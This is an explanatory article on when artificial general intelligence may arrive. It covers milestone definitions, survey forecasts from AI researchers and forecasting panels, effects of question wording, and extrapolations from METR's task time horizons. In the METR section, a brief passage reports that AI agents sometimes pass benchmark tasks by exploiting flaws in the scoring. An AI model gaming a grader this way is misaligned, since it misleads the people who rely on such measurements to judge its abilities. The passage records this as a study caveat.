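# AGI timelines: when artificial general intelligence may arrive, why forecasts differ, and whether sooner or later would be better

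## What AGI means and what a forecast date says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work, unlike a program that only plays chess. People debate when AGI will arrive and, to the extent that people can influence it, when it should arrive. The second question is whether a world that gets AGI in 2027 would fare better or worse than one that gets it in 2070 or 2100. Someone may well expect AGI within three years but prefer that it take thirty.

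Forecasts for AGI range from 2027 to after 2100. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he expected it in two to three years, and by AGI he meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Forecasts near the late end are for when machines could do every job. Some of the apparent disagreement therefore arises because forecasters are dating different events.

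### The milestones that people call AGI

The term AGI dates back to at least 1997. *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, a briefing by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, quotes a definition that Mark Gubrud wrote that year for a paper on international security: AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, and that can serve wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human mind. The AI company OpenAI used an economic definition in its 2018 charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but its *Planning for AGI and beyond* simply describes systems "generally smarter than humans". Others prefer the term transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever range of tasks it can do.

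*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems by performance (how well a system does a task) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do), instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. A "competent" AGI matches the median skilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks, and an "expert" one matches the 90th percentile.

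Because there are so many definitions of AGI, people can disagree even about whether it already exists. Some commentators held in early 2026 that it did. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) answered that AI was superhuman at some cognitive tasks but still worse than almost everyone at others, so it fell short of the prominent definitions. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers planning their route from the valley can sensibly talk about being inside the cloud, but the idea becomes much less useful at its edge, where the mist thickens gradually and nobody can say exactly when they entered it.

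A forecast is easier to check later if it names a precise milestone, so several groups have defined milestones narrower than AGI. The narrowest in common use is the Automated Coder, defined by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives an exact test, which supposes that a present-day AI company removes all its human coders and lets the AI use 5% of its computing power. The AI qualifies if the coding work would go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. In August 2026 the group gave a plainer version, in which the AI qualifies if the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An AI could pass either test and still be poor at law, medicine, or deciding which experiment to run.

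Researchers use the term "research taste" for the skill of setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher has this skill as well as coding ability. At that point, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The AI Futures Project compares the AI's taste with that of an imaginary human staff who are all as good as the company's top researcher.

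Expert-level performance in all cognitive work is a far broader milestone, and most people use "AGI" to mean something close to it. The AI Futures Project calls it Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, such an AI could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once. Superintelligence is a later milestone, where AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project defines "much better" as a lead over the best humans that is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

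The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls a standing panel of AI experts and practised forecasters, uses a slightly different definition of AGI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote gives a stricter definition, under which the system must beat top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

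*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey run by the research group AI Impacts, defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the stage at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This covers physical work such as plumbing and surgery as well as desk work. Because the machines must also be cheaper, an AI that did all office work superbly at three times the human wage would not qualify, though it could count as AGI under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. Respondents had to set aside tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

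Full automation of labour is the milestone at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. By this definition, it should arrive at about the same time as HLMI, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues were surprised to find the combined forecasts for the two some seventy years apart. Full automation comes last in this ordering because respondents date it last. Perhaps they picture machines actually taking over the jobs, despite the instruction about feasibility.

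One person can hold an early date for one milestone and a late date for another without contradiction. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50 percent chance that "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, will arrive by 2028. He said "full AGI", which would extend to feats such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). The gap could be much wider for milestones that lie further apart. An AI can write code on a computer and often test it within minutes, but rewiring an old house takes a robot that can crawl under the floor. A forecaster could reasonably put the Automated Coder in 2028 and full automation of labour in 2090, and a newspaper could quote either year as that person's date for AGI.

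### Medians and distributions

Even once the milestone is defined, a single year poorly describes what a forecaster believes. A forecast is a probability distribution that gives, for each future year, the chance that the milestone will have been reached by then. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance it will have been reached.

Suppose that at the end of 2026, two forecasters predict when AI will reach the same milestone. Amina's median is 2035, and she is fairly sure of her reasoning. Tom's median is 2045. He thinks present methods might get there quite soon, but that if they don't, it could take a century.

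| Chance of arrival by the end of | Amina | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 18% | 17% |
| 2035 | 50% | 32% |
| 2045 | 80% | 50% |
| 2060 | 93% | 64% |
| 2100 | 99% | 80% |

Amina and Tom give almost the same probability for 2030. A government deciding whether to have emergency plans ready by then would get nearly the same advice from both, but a headline comparing "2035" with "2045" would not show this. They differ mainly about the far future, with Amina leaving a 1% chance that the milestone will not have been reached by 2100 and Tom leaving 20%.

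The figures come from a lognormal curve, which is often used for waiting times because they cannot be negative and may be very long. If *m* is the median wait in years and *σ* measures how unsure the forecaster is, the chance of arrival within *t* years is Φ((ln *t* − ln *m*)/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Amina has *m* = 9 and *σ* = 0.9, and Tom has *m* = 19 and *σ* = 1.6. A larger *σ* puts more probability at both extremes, so Tom can have nearly the same chance of an early arrival as Amina even though his median is later.

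Real forecasts tend to have the same lopsided shape. Ord describes one by Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of *AI 2027*, for AI at the level of top experts. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also compares three forecasts from 2023 for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and finds that they overlap a lot despite very different medians.

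Ord worries that the public hears a named year as a deadline. If 2027 passes without AGI, many people will regard *AI 2027* as refuted, although it offered the year as an illustration of how things might go. Similarly, Amina will not have been wrong if 2031 begins without AGI, since she thought that outcome much more likely.

### Arrival date and transition speed

"Fast AGI" can mean that AGI arrives soon or that AI improves rapidly once AGI has arrived. The arrival date is the calendar year in which AI reaches a stated milestone. Transition speed, which much of the literature calls takeoff speed, is how quickly AI moves from roughly human level to far beyond it. An early or late arrival can be followed by a fast or slow transition. The following examples of these four combinations use invented dates.

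| | Slow transition | Fast transition |
|---|---|---|
| **Early arrival** | AI matches experts in 2029 and takes until 2045 to leave them far behind, so people have little time to prepare but years in which to adjust. | AI matches experts in 2029 and is far beyond them by 2030, with little time before the change or during it. |
| **Late arrival** | AI matches experts in 2070 and pulls far ahead only in the late 2080s, after decades of possible preparation and with years to adjust. | AI matches experts in 2070 and is far beyond them within months, so people must do nearly all their preparing in advance. |

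OpenAI wrote that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. That claim is about the columns of this table and does not by itself favour either row. Some people want AGI soon and a slow transition after it.

The gap between a forecaster's milestones suggests how fast they expect the transition to be. Someone who dates the Automated Coder to 2029 and superintelligence to 2030 expects a fast transition, while a superintelligence date of 2050 would imply a slow one. Forecasters can be as unsure of the speed as of the date. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, the transition from Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence sometimes takes months, and sometimes progress stalls until more computing power becomes available. Date and speed may also depend on each other, and people dispute whether a later start would make the transition more abrupt.

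### Forecasts with conditions attached

A forecast can be unconditional, giving the chance that something happens, or conditional, giving that chance if something else is true. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for one of each. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050.

It is easy to misread that 2050 as the date by which the experts think AGI as likely as not. The overall chance of arrival by 2050 is only half of 80%, or 40%. The experts' conditional 75% mark falls in 2065, so the overall chance passes 50% somewhere in the late 2050s. (The sum is rough, because it treats the medians of many people's answers as if they were one person's view.)

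Other conditions concern what happens in the world before AGI arrives. Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI on the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", but attached no such assumption to full automation of labour. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced a stronger condition, that its forecasts now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The group conceded that it had been unclear about this before, because its supplementary notes had implied an allowance for such slowdowns while some of its authors were explicitly assuming none. The Forecasting Research Institute's question has no such condition, so a panellist who expects laws, wars or an agreed pause to hold AGI back should give a later year.

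A missed date counts against a conditional forecast only if the condition held. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance of AGI by 2032 if nobody holds development back, and in 2029 the major governments agree on a ten-year pause. If 2032 then passes without AGI, that is no evidence against the 60%, because the condition failed. It would be evidence against the forecast if companies had pressed on at full speed and still had no AGI years later.

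To turn the 60% forecast, which assumes no pause, into an unconditional one, the forecaster also needs to estimate the chance of a pause and the chance that AGI arrives despite one. If a pause has a one-in-three chance, and AGI would still have a 15% chance of arriving by 2032 under it, the unconditional figure is ⅔ × 60% + ⅓ × 15% = 45%. The same forecaster can therefore give 60% or 45%, depending on whether the forecast assumes no pause, without changing their view of the technology.

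## When surveyed experts and forecasters expect AGI

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) when AGI will arrive. The panel's experts are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters, who have outstanding forecasting records, and a sample of the general public answer the same questions. The institute surveys all of them monthly to track what they believe about AI, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains.

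To count as AGI here, a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional at desk work. The institute uses professionals' 2025 performance as the standard, so it does not rise if professionals get better at their jobs.

### What the panel's dates imply

The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, they gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050, which makes the overall chance by 2039 20%. The median superforecaster also gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, on the same assumption, a 50% chance by 2047.

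Without the assumption that AGI arrives this century, an expert who gave exactly these answers would put a 50% chance on AGI by roughly 2057, rather than by 2050. With an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 50/80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

The figure of 2057 is only a rough guide to what the experts as a group believe, because medians of separate questions can come from different people, and perhaps no expert gave both answers. A panel of three shows the problem. Ana is certain that AGI will come this century and dates it to 2035. Ben gives the median answers above, an 80% chance and a date of 2050. Chloe gives a 40% chance, with a date of 2070 if it comes at all. The panel's medians are 80% and 2050. Ana reaches an overall even chance in 2035, Ben in 2057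 and Chloe not before 2100, so the middle date is 2057. If Ana and Chloe swapped probabilities but kept their dates, the medians would still be 80% and 2050. But Ana would no longer reach an even chance this century and Chloe would reach it in 2070, so the middle date would be 2070.

Strictly speaking, the panellists forecast when a majority of their own panel would agree that a system meets the definition. A majority of experts is a reasonable judge, but a system might meet the definition some years before most of them agreed that it did.

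The panel's first report misinterpreted an earlier question about panellists' opinions. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say, by 2030, that AI most closely matched a "rapid" progress scenario. The report presented this as the probability of the scenario itself, rather than the expected share of panellists who would choose it. In the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, a commenter welcomed a correction to the report and credited the blogger titotal with an important part in it. The institute's 2026 question about AGI avoids this confusion because it asks for the probability of one definite event.

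The same experts expect AI to complete long software tasks much sooner. Their median date is 2030 for AI that completes, with 80% success, tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The superforecasters' median is 2028 and the public's is 2037. The experts apparently expect about two decades between AI that can usually finish a day's programming and AI that beats most professionals at every desk job.

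The institute also repeated a question it had asked in the summer of 2025 about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. Panellists answered on a scale where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Between the two surveys, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

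### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about AI timelines since 2016, with nearly the same questions each time. It writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI venues. In October 2023 it contacted about 20,000 people, offered payment, and received 2,778 responses. To keep the survey short, it gave each person a random selection of the questions, so 1,714 people estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, would arrive. Another 774 gave estimates for full automation of labour, which covers every occupation.

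Grace and colleagues combined the answers into a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation, the corresponding years were 2037 and 2116. In the previous survey, which 738 researchers took in the summer of 2022, the 50% dates were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation.

The dates have not moved steadily in one direction. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of experts from 2012 and 2013. The poll defined high-level machine intelligence less strictly, as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and the median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050. In the first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, the combined date for HLMI was 2061, and by 2022 it had moved by only one year. The date for full automation moved more, from 2136 in 2016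 to 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers for full automation as 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for an even chance and 200 years for a 90% chance.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. The resulting report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The researchers' answers predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, at least some of which the LEAP panellists had seen when they answered.

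### Why the wording moves the date by decades

Small changes of opinion can shift forecasts of distant events by many years. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents brought forward their dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, by one year on average, while the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier.

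Part of the reason is that the curves differ in steepness. In the 2023 results, the chance of full automation rises from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a percentage point a year. If new evidence or a different phrasing lowered everyone's probabilities by ten points, the date for a 50% chance would be about twenty years later. The HLMI curve rises about two points a year between 10% and 50%, so the same change would delay its date by about five years.

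The largest wording effect is between tasks and occupations. In all three surveys from 2016 to 2023, the forecast date for full automation, which covers all occupations, was more than sixty years later than the date for HLMI, which covers all tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point to differences in how they asked the questions. Before dating full automation, respondents dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs than people who have only read the phrase "every task".

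A third question gives some idea of which date better reflects researchers' views. Grace and colleagues asked them how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the survey's 24 years for HLMI than to its 93 for full automation. However, the calculation covers one area at a time, and AI as a whole would reach human level only when the slowest area did. It also assumes no acceleration, although 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

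Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked, even when the milestone is the same. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half how likely the milestone was by each of a set of future years. The first group gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, 17 years away, while the second group didn't reach 50% until 2057, 34 years away. Because AI Impacts assigned the question forms at random, differences between the people in each group are unlikely to explain the gap.

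If people had settled beliefs, both forms of the question would give the same curve. A researcher who sees a 50% chance within 17 years should put the chance within 20 years a little above 50%. But the combined answers from the group asked for probabilities reached 50% only at 34 years, so their figure for 20 years was below 50%. Perhaps people given a nearby year start from a low probability and don't raise it enough, while people asked to name a year start from the present and don't go far enough out. The published date of 2047 blends the two groups' answers, which are 17 years apart.

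An even more extreme effect appeared in research connected with the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together superforecasters and specialists in AI and other dangers. The question was about the chance of human extinction, not the date of AGI. One group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the ordinary way. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she knows of only one instance of this result. She acknowledges, though, that experts' predictions are often inconsistent from one wording to another and that the survey's numbers are rough estimates.

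### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent supplied only three pairs of a year and a probability. To get a full forecast from these, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve like the lognormal. It gives the chance of arrival within *t* years as

F(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫₀^(*t*/*θ*) *x*^(*k*−1) e^(−*x*) d*x*

where *k* controls the curve's shape, *θ* stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability come to 100%. With only two adjustable numbers, the curve usually cannot pass through all three of a person's answers, so the fit is a compromise. Every gamma curve also climbs towards 100% eventually. A researcher who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that machines will never do every task has no way to express that in such a curve. LEAP's two-part question does leave room for AGI not to come, at least before 2100.

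The next step was to average the individual curves, year by year. Suppose that five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2035 at 90%, 60%, 10%, 5% and 5%. The median is 10%, but the two highest estimates raise the mean to 34%, well above what most of the group believes. Using the mean is defensible, since those two researchers may know something the others don't, but the choice between mean and median affects the forecast date.

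In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) tested how the choice of curve and the method of combining responses affect the forecast. Replacing the gamma distribution with more flexible curves hardly changed the combined forecast, but taking the median across respondents instead of the mean changed it a lot. So the fitted curve is probably a minor source of error in the 2047 date, and the way AI Impacts combined differing forecasts probably matters more.

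Surveyed experts and forecasters disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. Grace and colleagues reported a narrower uncertainty band around the combined forecast of the researchers they surveyed in 2023 than in 2022, but only because a larger sample let them estimate the average view more precisely. The researchers' individual predictions had not converged.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took its survey. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly doubted the value of a survey with such a low response rate. The reader argued that many AI researchers are not very worried about AI's risks, and that these researchers may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently if they had.

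Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that a 15% response rate is normal or even high for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but it suggested a rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A recent survey of AI researchers with similar recruitment got 4%. The AI Impacts invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

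Grace also checked whether enthusiasts had distorted the results. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had given the matter little or no thought gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as everyone else.

This is a good answer to the charge that worried researchers inflated the survey's estimates of risk. It is a weaker defence of the dates, because a researcher might take part out of excitement about rapid progress without being worried. There is less evidence on the dates, and some of it suggests that the published date is too late. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and those who did respond expected HLMI sooner than others, so a perfectly representative sample might give a slightly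 earlier date.

Even if every AI researcher answered a survey, who becomes an AI researcher could still skew the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that expert surveys may contain too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to US adults and to staff at the AI company Anthropic, which published the research. 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff and 5% of US workers expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. The second gap is harder to interpret, because people at an AI company do different work from most Americans, and much of it may be easier to automate. The question about discoveries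 was the same for everyone, so the gap in those answers reflects what the two groups believe about AI.

### Laboratory leaders and the whole range

The people who run AI laboratories give some of the earliest dates. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis forecast AGI in two to three years, down from three to five earlier in the year (Hunt, 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*). Shane Legg gives a 50% chance by 2028, but only for "minimal AGI".

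Leaders like these see systems before the public does, which is a reason to take them seriously. But they also have investors to persuade and staff to recruit, and someone who expected AGI in 2080 would be less likely to spend a career trying to build it. Hassabis also gave no probability, so readers can't tell whether two to three years is a median or a hopeful guess.

Some forecasters outside the laboratories give similarly early dates. In the AI Futures Project's November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development much. Only a few months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member with the earliest dates, had given a 50% chance of this happening by the start of 2029.

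Other forecasts fall in between. Grace and colleagues cite the forecasting website Metaculus, where the median forecast in 2023 was that AI would reach roughly human level in 2039. By 2025, the median had moved up to 2031. They also cite Samotsvety, a group of expert forecasters whose median was 2043.

| Forecaster and date of forecast | Milestone | Even-chance date, unless noted |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | "Likely" in 2027 |
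| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI": the cognitive tasks most people can do | 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | The full cognitive range of the human brain | 2028 to 2029, no probability given |
| Metaculus, 2025 | AI at roughly human level | 2031 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every desk job, by panel vote | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100; roughly 2057 overall |
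| AI researchers, 2023 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | HLMI | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour: every occupation | 2116 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Full automation of labour | 2164 |

Definitions explain some of this range, since automating AI research is a narrower achievement than automating every occupation. But Hassabis and the LEAP experts both describe AI that can do essentially all skilled mental work, and their dates are still more than twenty years apart. The LEAP definition adds a limit on cost and a majority vote, which might account for a few years. The rest looks like disagreement about how quickly AI will improve.

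## How forecasts of the late 2020s are built from measured trends

Before anyone could measure how well AI did a programmer's work, forecasters extrapolated computing power. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. Her lowest estimate was based on the operations a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴, and her highest on those performed by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹. She weighted these and several estimates in between, then projected algorithmic progress, chip prices and budgets to find when somebody could afford the training. Her median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she now thought that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to count as transformative.

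Forecasters still make most forecasts for the late 2020s by picking a measurable quantity, fitting its growth, deciding which value would count as the milestone, and calculating when the trend would reach that value. Cotra used the amount of computation a developer could afford. Newer forecasts use the length of the tasks AI can complete, how much it speeds up programmers, or how much money it earns. The milestone is usually the Automated Coder, because forecasters can measure coding best.

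### METR's time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because an ordinary benchmark score is a poor guide to what an AI could do in practice.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and times them. About four people usually try each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The AI gets the same instructions, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a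 failure, regardless of how long the AI takes.

METR then fits a curve for each AI. If *p* is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person *t* minutes, then

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

where *α* reflects the AI's general ability and *β* how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*) minutes. At 80% the left side is about 1.39, which makes the horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/*β*). If *β* were 0.6, an AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about eight hours.

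Such a number is easy to overinterpret. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, as a freelancer would be, and someone who already knew the code would often be quicker.

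Horizons have grown very fast. GPT-4 managed tasks of about four minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, managed about five hours. In January 2026 Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March her forecast already looked too low to her, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November METR published a new version of its test with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). By then, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

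The doubling time has shortened too. METR's first estimate was about seven months. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Using a suite with more long tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, compared with 196 days over the whole record. Faisal gives 3.6 months for November. A horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

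These growth rates are more reliable than the horizons themselves. In early 2026 METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable with its tasks at the time. AI agents also sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate.

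*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move all the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast by about five months at four months per doubling. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if METR happened to recruit stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

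Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always raise difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI and found little difference between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to half an hour was therefore much easier than going from half an hour to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential growth, since release dates play no part in the fitting. But anyone who extends the trend to tasks lasting months has to assume that difficulty keeps rising with length at roughly the same rate.

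### Which horizon an Automated Coder would need

To get a date from the trend, a forecaster must estimate the horizon an Automated Coder would need. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, Eli Lifland used an 80% horizon of 125 years of working time. Daniel Kokotajlo used three years, then cut this to one year in the spring after Opus 4.6 impressed him, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

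A required time horizon longer than any career could be reasonable, because large programs take teams hundreds of working years, and an AI may need a huge horizon on tidy benchmark tasks before it can handle much shorter jobs inside a company. But nobody can check whether one year or 125 years is closer to the true requirement.

How much this matters depends on the shape of the trend. The table starts from an 80% horizon of eight hours and counts 2,000 hours as a working year. In the middle column, every doubling takes four months. In the last column, the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

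| Horizon required | Wait with steady doublings | Wait with accelerating doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32 months | 23 months |
| 3 years | 38 months | 25 months |
| 10 years | 45 months | 28 months |
| 125 years | 60 months | 32 months |

If doubling times stay constant, the Automated Coder arrives 28 months later under Lifland's requirement than under Kokotajlo's newer one. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the difference is only nine months, because even infinitely many doublings would take a total of 40 months (4/(1 − 0.9)).

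The case for acceleration is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. A trend that leads to such an AI must reach infinity on some definite date, and a steady exponential never does. A toy model that came up in the comments on the AI Futures Project's December model shows how this could happen. Suppose that after *t* hours on a project a person has produced *h*₀ + *ht* and an AI *a*₀ + *at*. The AI starts ahead, but the person gains more from each extra hour. The person catches up at

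*t* = (*a*₀ − *h*₀)/(*h* − *a*)

which is the AI's horizon. If the head start is 10 and the person's rate is 1, raising the AI's rate from 0.5 to 0.9 lengthens the horizon from 20 hours to 100, and a further small rise to 0.99 takes it to 1,000. When the rates are equal, the person never catches up.

A physicist in the same discussion disagreed, arguing that an AI could be superhuman with a finite horizon. Someone who spends a quarter of a 40-year career writing software does ten years of it, so an AI that reliably completed ten-year tasks would already be superhuman. Chess programs overtook grandmasters long ago without being able to solve infinitely long puzzles. The physicist also doubted that the lines in the toy model should be straight, because an AI's chance of success tends to rise with the logarithm of its computing time and then level off.

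The physicist seems right that an Automated Coder does not need an infinite horizon, but it is still unclear how the trend will behave on the way to a long one. Doubling times have shortened since 2019, which could reflect either accelerating growth or a temporary spurt, since the two would look the same for a few years. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, favours a temporary spurt. It argues that companies have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes, and that growth will probably slow once this takes up a sizable share of their computing budgets.

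Another commenter thought the requirements were too high because METR had tested most models with only basic tools. An AI with a fairly short horizon might be able to build itself better tools, such as a system that splits a large job into parts and checks each part, and then complete much longer projects. One of the model's authors replied that METR had since tried other tools and was more confident in its set-up, but agreed that lowering the requirement a little would be reasonable.

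### Forecasting from coding uplift

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project called METR's suite "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*). By August the group relied most on coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) argue in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagree widely about how much the trend will accelerate.

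An uplift of 2 means that engineers finish their coding twice as fast as they would without AI. If AI did some share of the coding instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, an uplift of 2 would mean that AI did half the work, 4 would mean three quarters, and 20 would mean 95%.

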